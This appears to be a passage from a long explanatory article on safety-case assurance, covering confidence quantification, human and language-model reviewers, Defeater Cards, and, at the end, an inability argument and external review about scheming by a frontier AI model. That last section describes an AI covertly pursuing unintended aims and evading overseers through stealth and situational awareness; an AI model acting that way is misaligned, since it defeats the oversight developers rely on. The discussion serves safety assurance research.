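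Dempster–Shafer methods separate evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The analyst divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An analyst who has seen strong evidence on both sides might choose 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and one who has seen no evidence would choose 0, 0 and 1. An ordinary probability of 50 per cent could describe either of them. In one such method, by Cyra and Górski, the analyst multiplies belief in the premises by belief in the inference. If belief in the premises is 0.9, with no evidence against them, and belief in the inference is 0.8, the conclusion gets a belief of 0.72 and an uncertainty of 0.28.

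### NASA's search for counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such methods from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer.

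Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example and then, where possible, changed its facts while keeping the original rules and weights, so that nobody could easily blame a strange result on misuse of the method. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. For two of the others, the papers contained no worked example they could reproduce, and the example for the last was unsuitable for this kind of variation.

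One of the nine is a Dempster–Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues. In Graydon and Holloway's version of the example, a system has 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a formal proof shows that the design eliminates the hazard. A fault tree and tests show that the last is rare enough. The analyst rates the sufficiency of each proof at 0.8, and the fault tree and tests have a combined rating of 0.815. The method averages the ratings for the 21 hazards to get a rating for the whole argument.

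Now suppose that engineers entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so that its proof shows nothing useful. Its rating falls to 0.05:

```
All proofs intact:  (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21         =  0.801
One proof broken:   (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21  =  0.765
```

The rating hardly changes, and Graydon and Holloway conclude that the method would still accept the argument, even though there is no good evidence that one of the hazards is under control. If the ratings were probabilities, the chance that all 21 claims are true could not exceed 0.05, because claims can't be more likely to all be true than the least likely one is. Averaging the ratings wrongly implies that safety from 20 hazards can make up for danger from the other one.

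The average also depends on how the analyst divides up the hazards. If somebody merges the first 19 into one broad hazard, the broken proof accounts for a third of the average, which falls to about 0.56. Nothing about the system or the evidence has changed. (Graydon and Holloway give an even lower figure, apparently because they divided by 21 instead of 3.)

Other methods failed in different ways:

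- In a Bayesian method, cutting confidence that the hazard list is complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.
- One questionnaire asks whether there is information on the competence of the people who wrote the hazard log. An analyst could truthfully answer yes if the information showed that they were incompetent, and the method would then count the answer in the log's favour.
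- Cyra and Górski's method gave very low confidence in the safety of a system with 20 hazards, although the analyst had high confidence or better that engineers had dealt with each one.

The last example is a weaker counterexample. If each of 20 hazards has an independent 90 per cent chance of being under control, the chance that all 20 are under control is only 12 per cent. This result may seem wrong because people underestimate how quickly small doubts add up, rather than because the method is faulty.

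Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts to test any of the methods on people. In an experiment with 31 students, Cyra and Górski's method differed from the students' own assessments by about one step on a verbal scale, roughly as much as the students' assessments changed when they repeated them. But Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set up the method. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it did.

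Graydon and Holloway accept that a method with a counterexample might still do better on average than unaided judgement, but they hold that its proposers must show this with experiments or historical studies. They suggest testing whether different people get similar results for the same argument, whether acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Passing one of these tests would not be enough, because a method that always reported "medium" confidence would be perfectly repeatable. They advise against basing a decision to deploy a critical system on a method that nobody has validated, partly because people may trust a precise figure more than they should.

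Many practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. Of the 19 whom Barrett and colleagues interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 had negative views of these methods and only one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

### Ranking doubts when the total is unreliable

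Defenders of numerical scores can reply that a score may help developers decide which doubt to investigate next, even if nobody should believe the total. In the example of the broken proof, replacing it with a sound one would raise the misleading average by 0.036, while improving a good proof from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it by only 0.005. Although the average is far too high, the developer can compare these gains and see that the broken proof should be fixed first.

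Under the product rule, the ranking of two defeaters by how much refuting each would raise the total depends only on the premises they affect. In the cyber-misuse case, one defeater (D1) is that some novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and another (D2) is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting D1 would raise one premise from 0.6 to 0.85, which multiplies the total by 1.42, and that refuting D2 would raise another from 0.8 to 0.9, which multiplies it by 1.125. Refuting D1 therefore raises the total more, whatever the probabilities of the other five premises. The ranking could still be wrong if the estimates for these two premises are wrong. For example, if the first premise really started at 0.8, refuting D1 would multiply the total by only 1.06, less than refuting D2 would.

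Barrett and colleagues also consider how likely a defeater is to prove correct and how much work it would take to investigate. They recommend dealing first with defeaters that challenge the logic of the argument, and then with those that could force a major redesign. They score the rest by adding the defeater's probability to the gain in confidence from refuting it, and dividing by the effort. Each term can have its own weight, but here they set all the weights to 1:

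| | Probability that it is correct | Gain if refuted | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: attacks go undetected | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| D2: managers delay the shutdown | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The gain hardly affects the scores because it is much smaller than the probability. D1 would still score 1.25 and rank first even if refuting it added nothing to confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues recognise this imbalance and advise developers to check how the ranking changes with different weights.

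A method can also rank doubts badly. In the Bayesian example with the hazard list, losing all trust in the list lowers confidence by less than 4 percentage points, so a developer who relied on that figure would probably work on something else. Ranking is therefore most justified when the developer can see why one doubt matters more than another, as with D1 and D2, and can check that reasonable changes to the inputs don't change the order.

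Barrett and colleagues conclude that the total for a complete cyber-misuse case could easily fall to zero, and that the figures are useful mainly for comparing versions of an argument. They found that producing estimates can itself improve a safety case. They think the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how carefully the developer has tried to reduce them.

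### Soundness before probability

Bloomfield and Rushby also give the total a minor role. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they assess whether a case is logically sound, how probable its claims are, how well it has stood up to challenges, and what risks remain. Soundness comes first and is a yes-or-no judgement. They call a case sound if every interior step is deductive and the evidence for each claim at the bottom is weighty enough to pass a threshold. They calculate probabilities only for sound cases.

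This order deals with the broken proof. Once the reviewers discover the error, the claim about that hazard has no support, so the top claim has none either, and the other 20 hazards can't make up for it. The sum-of-doubts rule alone would not have helped much, because with a doubt of about 0.2 for each of the 21 hazards, it gives zero confidence whether or not the proof is broken.

To judge the weight of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby look at how much it changes the probability of a claim as well as how high the probability ends up. A report that moves a reviewer from 90 to 92 per cent leaves them fairly confident but has added little. For a second item of evidence, the improvement is:

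```
P(claim | both items)        P(second item | claim true, first item)
---------------------   =   ----------------------------------------
P(claim | first item)             P(second item | first item)
```

The ratio is largest when the second result is unlikely given the first result alone but likely if the claim is true. If the simulation and the road tests share every error, a favourable simulation makes favourable road tests certain. The ratio is then 1, and the road tests add no support for the claim. The formula therefore accounts for dependence when the reviewer decides whether the evidence is good enough.

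In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a method that uses different formulas depending on how the sub-claims are related. They report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it. They recommend it for comparing the cost of extra work with the confidence gained, and for checking whether confidence is well balanced across an argument. But the main tests are still whether the case is indefeasible and whether it survives challenges.

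A critic could object that soundness is not really a yes-or-no matter, because somebody has to choose the threshold for the evidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby do not say what it should be, presumably because it depends on the system. If the threshold is low, an argument can count as sound even though few people would accept it as a whole. For example, if the threshold is 90 per cent, an argument with seven independent premises that each just reach it is sound, but the chance that all seven are true is only 48 per cent. Calculating this probability after judging soundness reveals the problem. A regulator who wanted 95 per cent confidence that all seven were true would have to raise the threshold to about 99.3 per cent, or ask the developer for an argument that does not need all seven.

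## How reviews are done and how well they find flaws

Even if a regulator requires stronger evidence, someone still has to notice when the evidence falls short. Industries differ in who checks the evidence, how early they check it, and what they can do about a weak case.

### Who reviews a safety case

In the British nuclear industry, the company that holds the site licence writes the safety case, and inspectors from ONR, the regulator, assess it. ONR can withhold permission for major steps, such as starting up a reactor, and can order a plant to shut down.

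The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews safety cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, before it clears the pumps for sale. According to *Assurance Case Templates* (Chowdhury, 2021), the FDA also gives manufacturers feedback before they formally apply, and later uses data from pumps on the market to verify the safety argument.

Developers of driverless vehicles can follow UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It calls for a safety case and an independent assessment of it. Because the standard is voluntary, an assessor's refusal to confirm that a developer conforms to it does not by itself keep the vehicle off the road.

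Projects in defence, rail and other industries may also employ an independent safety assessor (ISA), who judges the safety case but takes no part in writing it. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) describes how British assessors should plan this work. The client may comment on the assessor's report before it is final, but may not veto it or insist on changes. In exceptional circumstances, the assessor can take a concern to more senior people than they normally deal with. Neither rule lets the assessor stop a project, so a warning works only if a manager or regulator acts on it. The rules also depend on the assessor doing the work, but the Nimrod's independent adviser signed off the safety case without reading the reports.

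The ISA Working Group warns that assessors may have little time and may find a serious problem when the developer has little time left to fix it. The formal assessment applies only to the final version of the safety case, but the group encourages assessors to raise concerns about drafts. If the shuttle's assessor noticed the gap about reversing in an early draft, the developer could still add a turning loop to the route. If the assessor noticed it a month before launch, the developer would be more likely to argue that reversing is safe enough.

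### The criteria in guidance for reviewers

The ISA Working Group uses "coverage" differently, to mean how much of the argument the assessor examines. "Depth" is how far down the assessor follows each chain of argument and evidence. The shuttle's assessor would have full coverage but little depth if they read only the headline figure for every hazard, and the reverse if they traced only the detection claim down to the simulator's logs.

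Partial coverage can easily miss a fault. Suppose a safety case lists 50 hazards and the controls for two of them don't work. An assessor who examines ten hazards at random has a 36 per cent chance of including at least one of those two. The group therefore recommends full coverage for systems that are complex, new or high-risk, and allows assessors to sample when a system is low-risk or differs little from an established one. An assessor who samples can choose the hazards with the worst consequences.

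The group wants assessors to decide how closely to review a safety case by considering how much harm the system could do and how likely the case is to contain serious mistakes. Developers with little experience of similar systems may make mistakes because the work is unfamiliar, and those with a lot of experience may become complacent. Assessors should not base the depth of review on the risk the case claims, because if the case contains a major error, the system may be far more dangerous than claimed, and a light review could miss the error.

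The group also compares lighter and more rigorous checks. The last column of this table adds the criteria that each rigorous check mainly tests:

| What the assessor examines | Lighter check | More rigorous check | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | Assess it informally | Analyse its completeness and correctness systematically | Coverage |
| Calculations | Ask whether they are plausible | Repeat them, try a different method, vary the inputs | Dependence, robustness |
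| Validity of evidence | Ask whether it is plausible | Compare it with independent data for the same environment | Dependence, relevance |
| Tests | Ask whether the results are plausible | Assess the method, coverage, conduct, results and applicability | Coverage, directness, relevance |

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) is written for authors as well as reviewers. To show that evidence is relevant, an author should justify any difference between the setting it came from and the setting in the claim. The argument should be comprehensive and able to withstand reasonable objections. Any assertion without evidence should be self-evident to people who work in the field.

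Chowdhury proposes twelve criteria. Five concern the structure of the case: correct notation, traceability, robustness, understandability and efficiency. The other seven concern its content: a convincing basis, rigorous reasoning, a good hazard analysis, completeness, proper use of repeated arguments, reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, and confidence.

Robustness in Chowdhury's list is about how far a change spreads through the document. A case could be robust in that sense, because every likely change affects only one branch, and still have almost no margin.

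To judge completeness, Chowdhury distinguishes claims by whether anyone can list everything they cover. Nobody can list every hazard of the shuttle, so the developer has to explain why the search for hazards was good enough. One could in principle list every image the shuttle's camera might record, but there are far too many to test, so the developer has to justify how it chooses a sample. The door interlock has only a few combinations of door position and vehicle movement, so engineers can check them all. When a claim contains the word "all", a reviewer can ask which of these situations applies.

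Chowdhury's twelve criteria do not include dependence between lines of evidence, although Chowdhury lists it when describing Kelly's earlier review method. A reviewer using only the twelve criteria could therefore approve two brake analyses without asking whether they started from the same drawing.

Chowdhury notes that authors often reuse arguments that have worked elsewhere, and that these may rest on assumptions that do not hold in the new case. A regulator is unlikely to check every reused argument, so the author should record where each one appears and why it is appropriate there. Chowdhury also supports refusing to review a case whose presentation makes it too hard to understand.

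One review method that Chowdhury surveys uses guide words (prompts like those Hawkins and Kelly apply to evidence) to find faults, and gives a brief suggested remedy for each.

Chowdhury showed how to apply the twelve criteria by trying them on a simple example, from the points of view of a developer and an external reviewer. Testing whether the criteria help would require comparing reviewers who use them with equally skilled reviewers who don't.

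### Two reviewers and three published safety cases

Some evidence about human reviewers comes from a 2006 study by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow:

- a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe
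- a Swiss store for radioactive waste in a rock formation called the Opalinus Clay, which had to remain stable for ten million years
- a preliminary study for managing all the airspace of a group of European states as a whole

Two members of the team read each argument separately and marked reasoning that they thought was faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies. The table counts only those:

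| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between aircraft | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 33 | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Each reviewer found about 60 per cent of the 45 fallacies on the combined list, but only 8 were found by both. Part of the difference arose because the argument about the distance between aircraft repeated one faulty inference many times. Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few, while reviewer B marked every instance. Without that type of fallacy in that argument, the overlap is still only 4 out of 29.

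The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies both reviewers missed, by the same method as for two lists of hazards. Reviewer B found 8 of reviewer A's 27 fallacies, or about 30 per cent. If B found the same share of all the fallacies, there were about 88, nearly twice as many as the pair found. Without the repeated inference, the estimate is about 60, of which they found 29. By either estimate the pair missed about half, although an overlap of eight or four fallacies is too small for a precise figure. The estimate would be too low if some fallacies are hard for everyone to spot, and too high if the reviewers were good at finding different kinds.

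Some of the faults mattered to the argument. The claim that a training programme for flight crews had a valid design rested on four premises, but three of them stated only that parts of the programme had been specified. In the airspace study, both reviewers noticed that the argument treated each region separately and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. This is a gap in coverage because the handovers could be dangerous even if every region were safe on its own.

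The study by Greenwell and colleagues had only two reviewers, both from the research team, and was not designed to measure agreement between reviewers. Reviewer A had more experience of logic and argument, which may explain why A found more kinds of fallacy. The reviewers decided between themselves what counted as a fallacy, with no independent standard to check against, and they later accepted as sound one passage that A had marked as a fallacy. They examined the form of the arguments and did not try to find out whether the systems were unsafe.

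### Criticising a security standard

In one study, a single analyst found many more faults in a document that committees had already reviewed and revised several times. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, examined the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. They turned the standard into a GSN argument, with its requirements as evidence and lower claims and its stated objectives as the claims above them. The diagram had to reproduce any vague wording or skipped step in the standard, so that faults in the standard would appear as faults in the argument.

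Graydon then criticised the argument one fragment at a time. He looked for hidden assumptions, known fallacies and supposedly independent lines of reasoning that relied on the same sub-argument. He also asked whether the standard should require more evidence, applying the rule that any useful evidence is necessary unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk and the confidence it would add. Finally, he checked whether each fault was in the standard itself or came from drawing the diagram.

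He identified 173 issues and discarded 52 of them (30 per cent) at the final check. Of the 121 that remained, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and 33 were other problems, mainly vagueness.

One issue was directness. Evaluators had to test a product against its specification and check the specification against the security requirements, but the standard did not require anyone to test the whole system directly against those requirements. A mistake in the specification check could therefore lead evaluators to approve a faulty product. At the highest level of assurance, the standard required mathematical proofs about the design but no evidence that the proofs were correct.

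Graydon and Kelly conclude that their method is feasible and finds interesting problems. However, their test of feasibility was easy to pass, because they would have considered the method infeasible only if more than 90 per cent of the issues came from errors in drawing the argument. They would have considered it excellent if fewer than 10 per cent did. They acknowledge there is no objective measure of how serious the issues are. Graydon was not a security specialist, so he could not systematically look for past experience that contradicted the argument. A specialist might have found more issues or dismissed some of these.

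The analyst who drew the diagram also spent several weeks on the work. A second analyst might have found many of the same issues by reading the standard for as long without drawing anything. The study had no such comparison, so how much the diagram helped is unknown. The study does show that patient criticism can find faults that earlier reviews left in place.

### The charge of confirmation bias

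Nancy Leveson objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because the people writing them set out to show that a system is safe. She wants certification to focus on trying to show that it is unsafe. Haddon-Cave similarly complained after the Nimrod inquiry that safety cases tend to support the conclusion the customer or designer wants.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group accepts that this criticism may well be justified. It points out that many official definitions of a safety case ask for an argument that the system is safe, which may itself encourage bias. It also describes several related biases that could affect the shuttle's developer:

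- Disconfirmation bias makes people examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. The developer might question every detail of two hits in the pilot service, but accept the simulator's low rate without opening its logs.
- Conservatism bias makes people reject new evidence that contradicts what they already believe. If the backup brake steps in more often each month, the developer might dismiss the trend because last year's calculation said it should be rare.
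- The observer-expectancy effect makes people misread data so that it gives the result they expected. An engineer who expects no late detections may classify a doubtful recording as a timely stop.

To counter positive bias, the group recommends that authors argue for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of the system, in one document or two, and that whoever is responsible for the risk consider both sides before deciding. The group does not want authors to argue only that the system is unsafe, because that could replace a positive bias with a negative one. It also thinks a well-argued case can succeed without supporting its top claim. For example, a case showing that nobody yet knows how safe the shuttle is at night would give the university the information it needs before extending the timetable.

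The group compares this arrangement to a court, which hears the prosecution and the defence before reaching a verdict. But in court different people argue the two sides, and each wants to win. A developer who writes both the safe and the unsafe case still wants the shuttle to enter service, and may write an unsafe case that is easy to answer. The comparison works better if someone outside the project writes the unsafe case and has the time and access to do it properly.

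The evidence only partly supports this reply. Greenwell's reviewers and Graydon were outsiders looking for faults, and they found dozens in other people's published documents. That is good evidence that outside criticism finds weaknesses that authors leave behind. It is much weaker evidence that criticism corrects bias, because authors also leave faults when they are careless, hurried or unfamiliar with logic. Greenwell's results also suggest that a single critic would miss many faults. Some of the critic's effort is also wasted, since Graydon had to discard nearly a third of the issues he first identified.

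No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers find more serious flaws when they try to show that a system is unsafe. Researchers could run one by planting known flaws in a realistic safety case and randomly assigning reviewers either to assess whether the system is safe or to argue that it isn't. Planting the flaws would give a known total, which Greenwell and colleagues lacked. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer could find every planted flaw by objecting to every line.

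### Language models as critics

Automated review began before large language models. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016), Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues tried to automate part of the review process because manual reviews need expensive expertise.

Researchers then tried models of the GPT-4 generation, with moderate success. In 2024, Viger and colleagues used a language model to write 171 defeaters for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. That year, Shahandashti and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo could suggest defeaters specific to a field, such as software bugs and environmental risks. In 2025, Gohar and colleagues called such approaches promising but limited in coverage and reliant on human oversight.

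Patrick Graydon objected in 2025 that some of this work had redefined "defeater" to mean a hazard or failure condition rather than a flaw in the logic. For example, "A camera may fail" describes something that could go wrong with the shuttle and belongs in the hazard analysis, while "The trials and the simulation use the same survey of walking speeds" describes a flaw in the argument. A model could produce hundreds of objections like the first without producing any like the second.

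Yu and colleagues tested language models on the review itself. They wrote formal rules for Kelly's review criteria, used the rules to write prompts, and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models detected and described some problems, but they sometimes invented things or wrote comments too general to help the developer. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. All four models are now far behind the best available, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

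The experiment scored reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. These scores don't measure what share of the known flaws a model finds, and a review could score well on all three while missing the most dangerous flaw in the case. A developer who wanted to rely on a model would need to know that share, and also what share of the model's objections are useless. Suppose a model finds eight of ten known flaws but makes 200 objections. At ten minutes each, an engineer would need more than 33 hours to check them. That might be worthwhile for a nuclear plant but not for a minor update to the shuttle.

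Safety cases from famous accidents would be a poor test of whether a model can find flaws, because its training data may include the accident inquiries. A model that finds the fuel leak in the Nimrod safety case, for example, may only be repeating the inquiry's findings. Researchers therefore need to test models on unpublished safety cases with planted flaws.

### Experts disagree about which objections are useful

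Even experts can find it hard to say which objections are useless. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed how two safety experts had rated the 171 defeaters from 2024. The experts gave separate marks for what the flaw was, where in the case it lay, and why it mattered. They gave 0 if the answer was absent or unacceptable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

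One defeater for the collider was that the case relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous losses from the particle beam. It scored 2 for what and where, but only 1 for why, because it added little beyond the point that the monitoring system might fail.

Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of ratings on which the experts agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

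| Part of the defeater | Kappa, cruise control | Kappa, collider |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

For the cruise control, the experts gave the same mark for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 per cent. Since both gave mostly 2s, chance alone would have produced 57 per cent:

```
kappa = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57)  ≈  −0.02
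```

The first expert called 19 of the 75 defeaters generic and the second called 24 generic. Their totals imply that they agreed on only five or six of these, about as many as if they had chosen at random. A developer who discarded every defeater that either expert called generic would therefore remove about half of the 75, while one who discarded only those that both called generic would remove about 7 or 8 per cent. The experts' individual rates, 25 and 32 per cent, don't show this disagreement.

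This study had only two experts, and they rated individual objections. They might agree more often on whether to accept a whole safety case. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using one expert's ratings to decide whether a language model is a good critic.

Rohlinger and colleagues propose to make the ratings more consistent by training a classifier on the defeaters that the experts agreed about. It compares the wording of each defeater with the wording of the assurance case and takes account of where in the case the defeater applies. Its average F1 score was 0.84. (An F1 score combines how often the classifier is right when it assigns a mark with how many of the defeaters deserving that mark it finds, and its maximum is 1.)

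A consistent classifier could help a developer sort a long list of objections. But it learns from the experts' marks and from similarities between texts, so it can't independently check whether an objection is true. An objection to the shuttle's case could use the right terms and name the right claim, but still be wrong about how the brakes work. Training only on examples the experts agree on also leaves out the disputed ones, where a developer most needs help.

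### Defeater Cards

When reviewers disagree, a record of why somebody raised or dismissed an objection becomes more important. *Defeater Cards*, a June 2026 paper by Gohar and others, including the whole team behind the taxonomy of defeaters, proposes a standard form for this. The idea comes partly from model cards, which describe the uses and limits of an AI model. Each card has an identifier, type, version, date and status, followed by answers to six questions. A card for the shuttle might look like this:

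| Question | What the card records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The claim or evidence affected, the objection and its source | No sub-claim covers reversing to the charging point; a site visit revealed this |
| Why? | The reason it matters, the assumptions behind it and its severity | The rear of the shuttle has no sensor, and people use the footpath at night |
| Who? | The people or tools involved and their expertise | An assessor with experience of depot vehicles |
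| When? | The trigger, the frequency and the stage of the system's life | Once a night, during normal service |
| Where? | The part of the system and the conditions | The drive system, near the charging point |
| How? | The remedy, its reliability and limits, and any remaining risk | Fit a rear sensor; it may not work when muddy |

To design the card, the researchers searched four databases and followed citations to related papers. They also included work on documentation from AI auditing and software engineering, for a total of 46 papers. Two of them independently labelled the problems and good practices described in these papers, then settled their differences. The result was 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, grouped into five themes:

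- where the defeater came from
- whether an outsider can audit the process
- why the defeater matters and where it applies
- how good the remedy is
- whether the record preserves challenges and replies

The researchers acknowledge that the literature on documenting defeaters is small and that the criteria partly reflect their own judgement.

They then filled in cards for two very different systems. One is a small drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and must detect other aircraft. Its safety argument assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, but according to the card, sensor calibration errors can make the combined result worse. This is useful to record because the original argument treated the sensors as backups for one another. The card also notes that the remedy is not available on every drone and that a risk of missing other aircraft remains.

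However, some entries on the drone's card are inconsistent. The card describes disagreements caused by radar clutter or a partly blocked view, but its main remedy is to stop the camera pointing too close to the sun, which would not address radar clutter. It reports that delays of more than 1.5 seconds broke a 2-second limit, although a delay of 1.6 seconds would not. It also attaches the defeater to claim C3.2, while the paper's text attaches it to G1.2. A complete card can still contain poor reasoning, but putting the entries side by side makes the problems easier to spot.

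The second card concerns a molecular program, a set of DNA strands whose reactions carry out a computation. The program is supposed to detect the order in which its inputs arrive. The timing tolerances in the safety argument came from idealised conditions, and laboratory work showed that changes in concentration could shift the timing. The card lists assumptions about the reactions that were missing from the original argument. Its status is "Mitigated", but further down it lists continuing sensitivity to temperature and to ageing chemicals. Someone who filtered the cards by status could miss those risks.

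The two examples show that the same form can describe defeaters in very different fields. The researchers report that people wrote cards reviewers could understand, but leave user studies to future work. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers with cards find more flaws, agree more often or waste less time than reviewers with ordinary notes.

The researchers also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team makes a safety case look robust by leaving out serious defeaters or documenting only minor ones. A folder of tidy cards could make such a case more persuasive. The researchers suggest formal rules for completeness, automatic searches of failure records and third-party assessment.

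At an hour each, filling in cards for all 171 defeaters from the 2024 study would also take one person more than four weeks. The researchers recommend starting with systems that change often and have separate development and maintenance teams, because a maintainer may have no other way to learn why someone dismissed an objection years earlier.

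## Reviews of safety cases for frontier AI models

Some of the newest safety cases concern frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Such a model has no fixed route or parts list, and a better one may replace it after only a few months. Developers therefore often start by arguing about what the model cannot do.

### The inability argument

In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model is safe to deploy because it lacks the abilities needed to cause a given harm. The argument has two premises:

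```
1. To cause this harm in this deployment, the model would need ability A.
2. The model does not have ability A.
Therefore the model cannot cause this harm in this deployment.
```

The conclusion follows deductively, so all the doubt is about the premises. The first premise is based on threat modelling, in which experts work out how the harm could happen and what it would take. Support for the second comes mainly from tests in which the developer sets the model tasks that require the ability, compares its scores with those of skilled people, and asks experts to try to get dangerous help from it. The developer also needs evidence that the testers gave the model a fair chance, with suitable tools and enough computing time.

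The campus shuttle's developer could similarly argue that the shuttle will never hit anybody at 40 km/h because its motor cannot drive it faster than 25 km/h. An engineer can check that by examining the motor. The developer of an AI model usually has only a record of tasks at which the model failed, and a model can fail for reasons other than inability. The argument is attractive because, if it succeeds, even a model with bad aims could not cause the harm, so the developer does not have to show that the model's aims are good.

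Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies heavily on inability arguments. Google defines "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes, and treats a model that reaches none of them as an acceptable risk. It requires a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level. A mistaken inability argument could therefore also leave a model without the safety case it needed.

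### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro when it is used inside the company. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. The researchers argued that a model would need both basic situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment) and the stealth of a highly skilled human (the ability to act without overseers noticing) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats the claim that both abilities are needed and reports that a later model solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

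A great deal depends on whether harm really requires both abilities. Suppose that, after seeing the tests, a reviewer still gives a 10 per cent chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10 per cent chance that it has enough situational awareness. The chance that it could cause harm is then:

| How the errors in the two sets of tests are related | If harm requires both abilities | If either ability is enough |
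|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% |

If harm requires both abilities, the two sets of tests give convergent support, because showing that either ability is missing is enough to rule out the harm. An error shared by both sets of tests is most damaging in this case. If either ability alone is enough for harm, the support is linked, and the developer has to show that both are missing.

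### The external review

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in total. Their combined expertise covered safety assurance, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case before. Stephen Barrett also worked on the 2025 study of the cyber-misuse case.

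They applied Assurance 2.0, a method that attaches defeaters to a positive argument. Robin Bloomfield, one of the method's two originators, was a co-author, so their favourable report is not an independent test of it.

The reviewers had DeepMind's published paper, the company's safety framework and the model card, a short public document about Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began. The reviewers had no description of the system as deployed, so they wrote one with eleven components, including tools, memory, monitors and the people who approve the model's work. In their view, DeepMind had tested only one of the eleven, the language model itself.

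Each reviewer first read the paper alone and listed doubts. Two of them then checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch and criticising the other's results. The team also worked out possible routes to harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Following Nancy Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe.

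Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters in the appendix where they check the logic. DeepMind, to its credit, had already noted 10 of them in its own paper, and the other 10 give some idea of what the outside reviewers added. The reviewers also report that many of their later findings were among the doubts they had listed on first reading, especially the doubts listed by more experienced members. A few experienced readers might therefore have found much of this in a week, without the rest of the procedure.

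### The concerns, criterion by criterion

Barrett and colleagues did not organise their concerns by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's six criteria. The sorting in this table is the present author's own, and some concerns could go in more than one row:

| Criterion | Concern about DeepMind's case |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Some routes to severe harm, such as an employee's mistake, may require neither stealth nor situational awareness |
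| Definition | "Severe harm" and "internal deployment" have no precise meaning |
| Dependence | Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests are variations on one pattern |
| Directness | A model can fail the tests because it is bad at using tools, even if it has the ability in question |
| Relevance | The tests mainly examined the model alone, but employees would use it with tools and memory |
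| Robustness | The developer is trying to improve abilities that the argument needs the model to lack |

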